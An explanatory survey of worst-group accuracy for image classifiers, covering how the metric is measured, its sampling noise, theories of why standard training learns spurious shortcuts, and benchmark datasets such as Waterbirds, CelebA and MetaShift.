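# Worst-group performance of image classifiers under distribution shift and spurious correlations

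## What worst-group performance is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird", or "diseased" or "healthy". Developers train it on labelled images and usually report only its average accuracy, the share of new images it labels correctly. A classifier with 97% average accuracy may still be right on barely half the images in some small group, and its average accuracy drops if that group is more common where people use the classifier. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group in a list that the evaluator fixes in advance. Researchers use it to study distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it later has to label.

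Many of these failures occur because some property of the training images correlates with the label but isn't what the label describes, such as the background behind a bird, a chest drain in an X-ray, or the hospital that took the scan. A classifier can do very well in training by relying on that property, but it then fails on images that don't follow the usual pattern.

### Labels, attributes and groups

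Every image has a label y, which the classifier must predict, and one or more attributes a, which are other properties of the image. A group is a set of images that share a label, an attribute or both. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) treats each combination of label and attribute as one group, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also allows groups defined by the label alone or by an attribute alone, such as patients of one sex. The core features are whatever in the image determines the label. A spurious attribute is one that is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere.

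The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists how many images each group has, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the same counts.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
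| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A classifier that predicts "waterbird" or "landbird" based only on whether the background is water or land is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Trained classifiers show the same pattern, though it is usually less extreme. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier fitted to the features of a small pretrained network was 97.3% accurate on landbirds on land but 56.5% accurate on waterbirds on land, which is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

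### What "average accuracy" averages

The same background rule scores 95.0% on the Waterbirds training images but 50.0% on the test images, because only the test set has as many images on land as on water within each class. The test set has three and a half times as many landbirds as waterbirds, although Luo and colleagues call it approximately group-balanced. Any average over groups therefore depends on how the groups are weighted, and papers use different weights.

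Suppose a classifier gets 99%, 80%, 60% and 95% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Weighting each group by its share of the training set gives an average of 96.9%. Counting every test image once gives 86.8%. The plain mean of the four group accuracies is 83.5%. All three conventions are defensible. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses the plain mean, which Yang and colleagues report separately as "adjusted accuracy". The choice of weights alone changes the average in this example by up to 13 points, which a reader comparing papers without checking the weights could easily mistake for a difference between methods.

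The problem is smaller for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that the CelebA test set has roughly the same group proportions as the training set. Counting every test image once therefore already weights the groups in roughly those proportions. But the rarest group then barely affects the average. Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 test images, so a classifier that misclassified all of them could still have an average accuracy of 99.1%.

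### Why the worst group stands in for every mixture

Write P_g for the distribution of images within group g, and α_g for that group's share of the training data. The training distribution is then a mixture:

P = Σ α_g P_g

In use the groups may occur in other proportions β_g, which nobody knows in advance, so the classifier faces Q = Σ β_g P_g. Let L_g(f) be the average loss of classifier f on group g, where the loss is a penalty for a bad answer. The loss under the new mixture is

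L_Q(f) = Σ β_g L_g(f)

This is a weighted average of the group losses, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Such an average cannot exceed the largest of the group losses, and it equals the largest when all the weight falls on the worst group. So

sup_β Σ β_g L_g(f) = max_g L_g(f)

The classifier that does best under the least favourable mixture is therefore the one whose largest group loss is smallest. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L_g is one minus the accuracy on group g, so minimising the largest group loss is the same as maximising worst-group accuracy. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), instead minimises Σ α_g L_g, in which waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%.

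The argument holds only if each P_g stays fixed while the group proportions change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most of the methods it compared fell notably. The criterion is also very cautious, since it guards against the case where every image shows a waterbird on land. A user who knows that the proportions will stay close to those of the training set may be accepting a trade-off for protection they don't need.

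Higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision. When every image in a group has the same label, accuracy on that group is recall, such as the share of waterbirds on land that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of images the classifier labels "waterbird" that are waterbirds. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of both land groups, and the groups appear in the same proportions as in the training set. Of 3,554 birds on land, 56 are waterbirds, and the classifier finds about 50 of them. It also labels about 350 landbirds as waterbirds, so only about one in eight of its "waterbird" labels is correct. On the datasets that Yang and colleagues plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They consider that alarming for medical diagnosis, where false alarms can also do harm.

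### Four kinds of subpopulation shift, and domain shift

A change in how common each group is goes by the name of subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues divide it into four basic types, and they derive the division from Bayes' rule. They assume that core features x_core and attributes a fully describe an image x, and write the probability of a label as

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

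They assume that the first factor, the link between core features and label, is the same in training and in use. Problems can then come from changes in the attribute factor in the middle or the class factor P(y) at the end.

In a *spurious correlation*, the attribute is much more common with one label than the core features alone would explain, and this no longer holds when the classifier is used. Water backgrounds in photos of waterbirds are an example. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of the link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when label and attribute are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Applied to the training counts, their formula gives about 0.67 for Waterbirds and only 0.11 for CelebA. Blond men are very rare in CelebA, but most women are not blond either, so gender is a weak guide to hair colour.

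In *attribute imbalance*, some attribute value is rare in training, but equally rare for every label. For example, an archive of chest X-rays might contain few patients under thirty, with the same proportion of them ill as among older patients. Being under thirty then doesn't help predict illness, but the classifier has few X-rays of young patients to learn from.

Class imbalance means that one label is rare. Only 14.9% of CelebA's training portraits show blond hair, so a classifier does well on average by predicting "not blond" when it is uncertain.

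In *attribute generalisation*, some attribute value is entirely missing from the training data. MetaShift is a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings. In the version Luo and colleagues use, the training cats are on beds and sofas and the training dogs are with benches and bikes, while every test animal is with a shelf. Yang and colleagues use a different split under the same name and classify it only as spurious correlation, so results on "MetaShift" do not always refer to the same problem.

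Real datasets mix the types. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having the first three, so we cannot tell from an improvement on Waterbirds alone which of them a method has addressed.

In domain shift, the test images come from a source that was absent from training, such as a new hospital. If a classifier is trained on scans from two hospitals and the proportion from each later changes, that is subpopulation shift, and the mixture argument applies. A third hospital has its own scanners and patients, and no reweighting of the first two reproduces its images. In the notation above, its α_g is zero, and its L_g cannot be estimated from the training data. The distinction between domain shift and attribute generalisation is not sharp, since one could call the hospital an attribute and the third hospital an unseen value of it. Under either label, good accuracy on the worst training group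 does not guarantee good accuracy on a source absent from training.

### Which groups are on the list

Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined, and it can miss a failure that cuts across them. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested this by adding two artificial artifacts to real images and treating only one as known. Comparing images with and without the known artifact revealed a performance gap that grew with the bias, but it missed the much larger gaps that the second artifact caused. An automatic search for subgroups found those larger gaps without annotations for either artifact.

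The groups that show a failure may also differ from the groups that explain it. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), accuracy varied across one set of subgroups because of a spurious correlation between the label and a different attribute. Correcting for those subgroups helped less than correcting for the combinations of label and attribute that produced the gap, and minimum accuracy differed by up to 0.21.

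Instead of listing groups in advance, an evaluator can choose only the group size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up a chosen fraction of the data. The method fits a model that predicts the loss from recorded characteristics, uses it to find the part of the data where the loss is highest, corrects for error in the fitted model, and gives a confidence interval. The evaluator still has to choose which characteristics to record. Listing more and finer groups is simpler, but each group then has fewer test images.

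### How noisy the measure is

Accuracy is a proportion, so if the true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n test images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. The smallest test groups have 642 images in Waterbirds and 180 in CelebA.

| True accuracy | Standard error, 642 images | Standard error, 180 images |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
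| 75% | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

An average accuracy of 95% over all of CelebA's test images has a standard error of about 0.15 points. By comparison, the 56.5% accuracy that *Fisher-Glass Learning* measured on waterbirds on land has a confidence interval of roughly 53% to 60%.

The "±" that papers print beside worst-group accuracy usually measures variation between training runs, not the sampling error from a small test group. Luo and colleagues report 85.7% for their method on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs. If blond men are the worst group, the sampling error from having only 180 of them is about 2.6 points, and retraining on the same data and testing on the same 180 portraits does little to reduce it. The error bars of Idrissi and colleagues likewise reflect data shuffling, subsampling and random initialisation.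 On CelebA they report 86.9% for Group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and 85.6% for cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. That gap amounts to between two and three photographs of blond men. Two methods tested on the same images share some of their sampling error, so an image-by-image comparison is more precise than the two separate intervals suggest, but it requires the individual predictions.

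The standard error formula becomes unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A classifier that is right on all 180 images has an estimated standard error of zero, which is too small. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian test for small groups.

Some papers' results differ by far more than sampling error can explain. For standard training on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, Luo and colleagues 73.2% and Idrissi and colleagues 85.5%. Idrissi and colleagues chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups, while the figure from Yang and colleagues comes from a setting without that information. Reported worst-group accuracy therefore depends partly on how researchers select the model.

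The lowest measured group accuracy underestimates the true worst-group accuracy on average. Each group's measured accuracy is right on average over repeated test samples, but the minimum tends to pick a group that scored low by chance. Formally, E[min_g Y_g] ≤ min_g E[Y_g] by Jensen's inequality, because the minimum is a concave function. If every group has a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 89.3% with two groups of 642 images each, a little under 88% with four groups of 180, and about 83% with ten groups of 50. The bias nearly vanishes when one group is far worse than the rest, since that group almost always has the lowest measured accuracy. It is largest when the groups are equally accurate, so it most understates the performance of methods that succeed in equalising them.

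Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in measures of the gap between groups, which come out too large. On a real income dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups that were no longer significant after the correction. They also warn against using the bootstrap to get confidence intervals. The bootstrap redraws the test set many times with replacement and recomputes the measure each time, which adds more noise, and the resulting intervals missed the true gap far more often than they should. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a clinical study, builds its intervals for worst-case performance this way, picking the worst group again in each of 1,000 redrawn samples. The same concern probably applies there, at least where several patient groups have similar performance.

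The best way to improve estimates for rare groups is to collect more test images from them, where possible. Otherwise, evaluators tend to drop very small groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), and a dropped group cannot be identified as the worst. That paper uses information from related groups to estimate each group's performance, and reports usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such smoothing often lowers the variance of each group's estimate but introduces some bias. A group that performs much worse than related groups may then appear closer to them than it is.

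## Theory: why training on average loss fails some groups

Sometimes the classifier with the lowest average loss relies on the background, and low worst-group accuracy is then a consequence of the training objective. This can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers also rely on the background in datasets like Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label.

### A model with two cues

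Suppose half of all images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and a classifier receives only two cues. The core cue, say the outline of a blurry bird, points to the right label in 90% of images. The background agrees with the label in 95%. Given the label, the two cues are independent. Write c = +1 if the core cue points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird", and define b the same way for the background. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "waterbird" are

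c ln(0.90/0.10) + b ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20c + 2.94b

When the two cues disagree, the background outweighs the core cue, so the rule with the best average accuracy always predicts the label that the background indicates. The core cue affects only the confidence of that prediction.

| Core cue | Background | Share of images | Best average rule | Core-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | Right | Right |
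| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | Wrong | Wrong |

The background rule has the highest average accuracy, at 95%, but scores 0% on the minority groups, where the background doesn't match the bird. A rule that uses only core features scores 90% on every group. Choosing the background rule over this one raises average accuracy by 5 points and lowers worst-group accuracy by 90. More images from the same mixture would not help, because the background rule would still have the highest average accuracy.

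If a fraction m of the images seen in use have mismatched backgrounds, the background rule's accuracy is 1 − m, so the core-only rule is more accurate on average when m is above 10%. If the training groups were equally common, the background would match the label half the time, and its weight would be ln 1 = 0.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression with many features. It derives a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, which implies that relying on that feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training data.

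### Why the background matters even when the bird is enough

If the core cue were always right, its weight in the formula above would be infinite and the best average rule would ignore the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why standard training still fails in this case. They designed tasks that should be easy because the core features fully determine the label and keep the same distribution everywhere. The spurious attribute takes two values in training and is independent of the core features given the label. The classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to disentangle them.

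The analysis uses the margin, which is the classifier's score for an image multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so a positive margin means a correct answer. Many linear classifiers may separate the same training images. Under some conditions, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

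In the simplest version of the task, the core feature equals the label y and the background equals +B or −B. The max-margin classifier must satisfy w_core + B·w_bg ≥ 1 on majority images and w_core − B·w_bg ≥ 1 on minority images. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1 and w_bg = 0, so the classifier doesn't use the background, however rare the minority images are. This version therefore doesn't reproduce the failure.

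Real core features have many dimensions, and separating more images takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). A classifier can therefore save on weights by using the background for the majority images and the core features only for the few minority images that remain. They call the difference in required weights a *geometric skew*. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. With the background coded as ±1, the max-margin classifier satisfies

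1 − 2√r ≤ w_bg ≤ 1/r − 1

The background weight is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04 and at most 0.11 when r is 0.9. The lower bound is informative only when r is below 0.25. The proof also relies on the observation that the weights grow, rather than deriving it. Nagarajan and colleagues only suggest that this growth occurs because larger samples contain rarer and harder images.

The same geometry may explain some failures where the attribute is uncorrelated with the label. In one experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. The accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by about 20 points or more when every test image was tinted green.

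*Statistical skew* arises because training stops after a finite time. At first all images have about the same loss, so each step moves the background weight in proportion to pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B, where p is the share of images whose background agrees with the label. Later steps could undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. After training time t, the background's contribution to the score, relative to that of the core features, is at most of the order of

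ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

The numerator is the background's weight in the two-cue model, which is 2.94 at p = 0.95. Because the ratio declines logarithmically, halving it requires roughly squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the majority images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. Copies don't change which classifier has the largest margin, yet networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature. They also prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks when both skews are absent. They expect deep networks to fail in other ways too on harder tasks.

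Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the failure to the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as margins grow, and for separable data this leads to the max-margin classifier. In their linear task, each image has a shortcut feature equal to ±B, a core feature equal to the label, and many noise features. They trained on 1,000 images with 300 features, B = 10 and a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The classifier fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority group and about 30% on the minority group.

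The main step of the proof compares the squared weight norms of two solutions. Using only the core feature requires a squared norm of 1. Using only the shortcut requires just 1/B², but it misclassifies the k minority images in the training set. The classifier can fit those images through their individual noise. Adding their noise vectors to the weights, each multiplied by its image's label, raises their margins in proportion to the number of features d and changes the other images' margins only in proportion to √d. This correction adds roughly 4k/d to the squared norm. With ten minority images, 300 features and B = 10, the total is about 0.14, well below the 1 required by the core feature. The memorized noise doesn't help classify new images, so accuracy on new minority images is worse than random.

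This is arguably also a geometric skew, since fitting a few images through noise takes smaller weights than fitting all of them through the core feature. The theorem requires the shortcut to be large in scale and the features to outnumber the minority images by a sufficient factor, but the features need not outnumber all the training images. Puli and colleagues show that, with fewer features than images, a linear classifier that gives every training image exactly the same margin uses only the core feature. Their remedy is a family of losses that push margins towards a common value.

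### Simplicity bias

A background may also be easier to learn than a bird. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "three-slab" feature, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides, needs two.

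When a linear feature and a three-slab feature each determine the label, a network with one hidden layer provably relies almost entirely on the linear feature after a few steps of gradient descent, while its weights on the slab feature barely move from their starting values. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the proof depends on the gradients growing steadily for the linear feature and fluctuating for the slab feature. Part of the reason is that the slab feature's average value is zero for both classes, so a linear response to it doesn't help on average.

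Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half predicted the label. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect, although one of those networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In a synthetic test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95%, though they reached 100% when it was removed. In the two-cue model, the classifier relies on the background because it is more accurate, but here the networks relied on a less accurate feature, so average accuracy suffered too.

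It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious attributes are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that demonstrations of simplicity bias used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

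The bias also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing only the activation function, the nonlinear function at each neuron, shifted which half of a similar collage the network relied on. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can widen performance gaps between groups even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if one group's images are more complex for the model.

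LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, describe more precisely when the simple feature keeps a network from learning the core one. They study a network with two trained layers. The label depends on whether two input coordinates have the same sign, so neither coordinate is informative alone, while a third coordinate is a linear shortcut.

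The network's weights on the shortcut grow exponentially at first, which gives most images large margins. These margins shrink the gradients, so the core feature stays suppressed. As the number of dimensions grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

That theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero. With a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too, in a separate set of neurons, while keeping the shortcut. Last-layer retraining refits only the final layer, so it depends on the network having already learned the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that spurious features are learned faster early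 in training, but it approximates a very wide network as a linear model of its weights.

More data can favour either reliable or spurious features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. A shortcut that is wrong 5% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per image, so a perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total after about 35,000 images. More data therefore rules out crude shortcuts, but it can also make a complex cue worth learning when that cue is unreliable elsewhere. In that case, a smaller dataset gives some protection. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

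### Whether larger models make it worse

A network large enough to fit every training image can classify the majority by background and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied the effect of model size using a reweighted loss, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the training set so that every group counts equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features in a simple classifier. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 features and was at most 57.6% for models that fitted all the training data. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

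The theory assumes a noisy core feature, a nearly noise-free spurious feature and a large number of noise features. In a large enough model, each image's noise is almost unrelated to every other image's, so the model can fit one image through its noise without affecting the rest. Each memorised image adds to the squared size of the weights. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority images, so the squared size of its weights grows with the number of those images, n_min. One that uses the core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all n training images, because the core feature is noisy in every group. When n_min is far below n, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smallest weights.

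Reweighting does not change this outcome, because once a linear model can separate the training data, the reweighted and ordinary losses both lead to the same max-margin classifier. Removing majority images does change it, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer images to memorise. After cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had better worst-group accuracy.

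The formal theorem covers a much more extreme imbalance than the benchmarks have. It shows that large models have a worst-group accuracy of at most one third when the minority makes up no more than 1 in 2,001 training images. In Waterbirds, the minority makes up about 1 in 20. The broader idea of memorisation has some direct support. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority images but have little effect on majority images.

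Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They used standard training, without group information, and varied the depth and width of several families of image and language models. Larger models never had clearly lower worst-group accuracy. For models pretrained on another dataset, size helped on Waterbirds and on a language task but made little difference on CelebA. Models trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

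The two sets of experiments are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also found that standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size. Their small models did well because reweighting helped them, and large models lost that benefit. Pham and colleagues never reweighted, so their small models didn't have this advantage. Their result with pretrained models also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since a larger network may have learned better features during pretraining.

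There is therefore little reason to choose a smaller model when group labels are unavailable. Even with group labels, reweighting may not work on a large model, and Group DRO has a similar problem unless regularisation is strong. Puli and colleagues also show that a model can rely on a shortcut without having more parameters than training images.

### Why images and labels alone don't identify the spurious attribute

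The two-cue model assumes we already know which cue is the bird, but we can't tell from the percentages. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) formalize this as an impossibility result in *ZIN*. In their example, the data come in equal parts from two environments, such as two hospitals, but nobody recorded which images came from which. In the pooled data, cue 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time and cue 2 85%.

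These data could have arisen in two ways. Cue 1 may be the core cue, with a constant 75% agreement, while cue 2 agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or cue 2 may be the core cue, with a constant 85% agreement, while cue 1 agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In both cases, the pooled data have both cues agreeing with the label in 63.75% of images, only cue 1 in 11.25%, only cue 2 in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must fail in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative explanation exists for a broad class of data distributions.

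One experiment tested this on two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, shape was the core feature and colour was spurious, and in the other the roles were reversed. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environments known? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
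| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure gives more weight to images that a biased model gets wrong, and EIIL uses a biased model to infer the environments. Both depend on an assumption about which feature the biased model will learn. EIIL's assumption was right on the dataset where colour was spurious but wrong on the one where colour was core. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, and it did reasonably well on both datasets because it had the environment labels.

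Group labels provide the missing information directly. Lin and colleagues show that other recorded variables, such as the time or place of a photograph, can also provide it under two conditions. The variable must add no information about the label once the core features are known. It must also be possible to use the variable to split the data so that each spurious feature's link to the label differs between the parts. In their setting, these conditions are both necessary and sufficient. On a CelebA task of recognising smiles, where gender was spurious, their method's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one extra annotation to 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0%.

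Environment labels help little if the environments are too similar. If chest drains accompany a collapsed lung equally often at two hospitals, comparing the hospitals doesn't reveal that the drain is spurious. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that the penalty in the usual version of invariant risk minimisation offers little protection in such cases, because a classifier that relies on spurious features can satisfy it too.

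Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number γ to measure how much the spurious features differ between environments. If γ is zero, it may be impossible to identify the core features even with unlimited data. In one structured version of their model, the number of images needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Images from a few very different hospitals could therefore be more useful than images from many similar ones.

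Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data are sufficient to identify the core features by exhaustive search, but no efficient algorithm can find them if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, so they don't imply that the search is infeasible for ordinary photographs.

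## Image datasets built to expose reliance on a spurious attribute

The theory above assumes that the spurious feature is known. This is rarely certain with ordinary photographs, so researchers build datasets where they know which attribute is spurious. Some researchers draw or paste the attribute into the image, some select photographs so that it correlates with the label, and others use a correlation already present in the data. More control makes the cause of a failure clearer but makes the images less like ordinary photographs.

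### A planted colour and a planted background

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made Colored MNIST from grey images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a classifier that identified every digit correctly would match the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but swapped the colour for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.

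In the pooled training data, colour therefore agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, the same percentages as in the example from Lin and colleagues. Colour is the better cue on average, so standard training should produce a classifier that relies on it. A simple network trained this way was 87.4% accurate on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy on new images from the training environments, so the first network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

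Waterbirds isolates a different failure, because the bird always determines the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with the species and outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

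Like the test set, the validation set is balanced between land and water backgrounds, so it has more images of the rare groups than it would at the training proportions. For example, it has 133 waterbirds on land instead of about 14. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training set, making it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

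### Correlations in unedited photographs

CelebA has a naturally occurring correlation between hair colour and gender, both of which Sagawa and colleagues took from the annotations that came with the portraits. Luo and colleagues report that the training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. The portraits without blond hair are split almost evenly, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men.

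*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes most of the women as blond, but by these counts only 24% are. Gender can therefore change the classification only when the hair color is ambiguous.

MetaShift also uses unedited photographs, but lets researchers vary the strength of the correlation. Liang and Zou (2022) built it from Visual Genome, which labels the objects in each photograph. They sorted the images of each class by context, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with frisbee", which gave 12,868 sets across 410 classes.

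In one of Liang and Zou's tasks, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. The training set always has 1,700 images, and only the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs (the minority share) changes. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% with a minority share of 12%, 70.1% with 6% and 56.2% with 1%, which is 17 images. The balanced test set has 576 images, or 144 per group, so the drop from 71.5% to 70.1% is a difference of two images. The code for standard training up-samples minority domains, as Liang and Zou point out, so training without up-sampling might do worse.

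In another task, Liang and Zou changed only the training dogs. The training cats were always on sofas or beds, and the test images were always the same 129 dogs with a shelf. They measured how far each set of training dogs was from the test dogs by how often the contexts of the two sets overlap in photographs.

| Context of the training dogs | Distance from the test dogs | Accuracy on the test dogs |
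|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, bed | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| Bag, box | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| Bench, bike | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boat, surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0% |

The choice of training dogs clearly caused the drop, but the background may not be the reason, since dogs on surfboards may also differ from dogs near shelves in pose or size. Later papers reuse the bench-and-bike version with different images. For example, *Discover and Cure* (2023) lists 380 cats on beds, while Luo and colleagues have 348.

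NICO++ contains photographs of many categories in the same set of contexts. *NICO++* (2022) groups these contexts into location, background and time. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, 60 categories and six contexts make 360 groups, at least one of which has no training images. For a group without training images, the classifier has to recognise a familiar category in a familiar context without having seen the two together. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) rearranges the photographs so that each of six broad categories appears in one context 95% of the time. This produces a spurious correlation as strong as the one in Waterbirds without editing any images.

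### Swapped backgrounds and unseen subclasses

ImageNet-9 measures how much classifiers trained on ordinary photographs rely on backgrounds. It covers nine broad classes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares accuracy on two test sets, one with each object placed on a background from its own class and one with each object placed on a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy is called the background gap. Both sets contain edited images, so damage from the editing should lower accuracy on both and largely cancel out. The paper also reports that models can classify accurately from backgrounds alone.

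Living17 changes the object between training and testing, rather than its surroundings. It comes from a method in *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) that merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and then uses different subclasses for training and testing. For a broad class such as tableware, the training images might show beer glasses and the test images plates. Santurkar and colleagues used human participants to check that the tasks were feasible.

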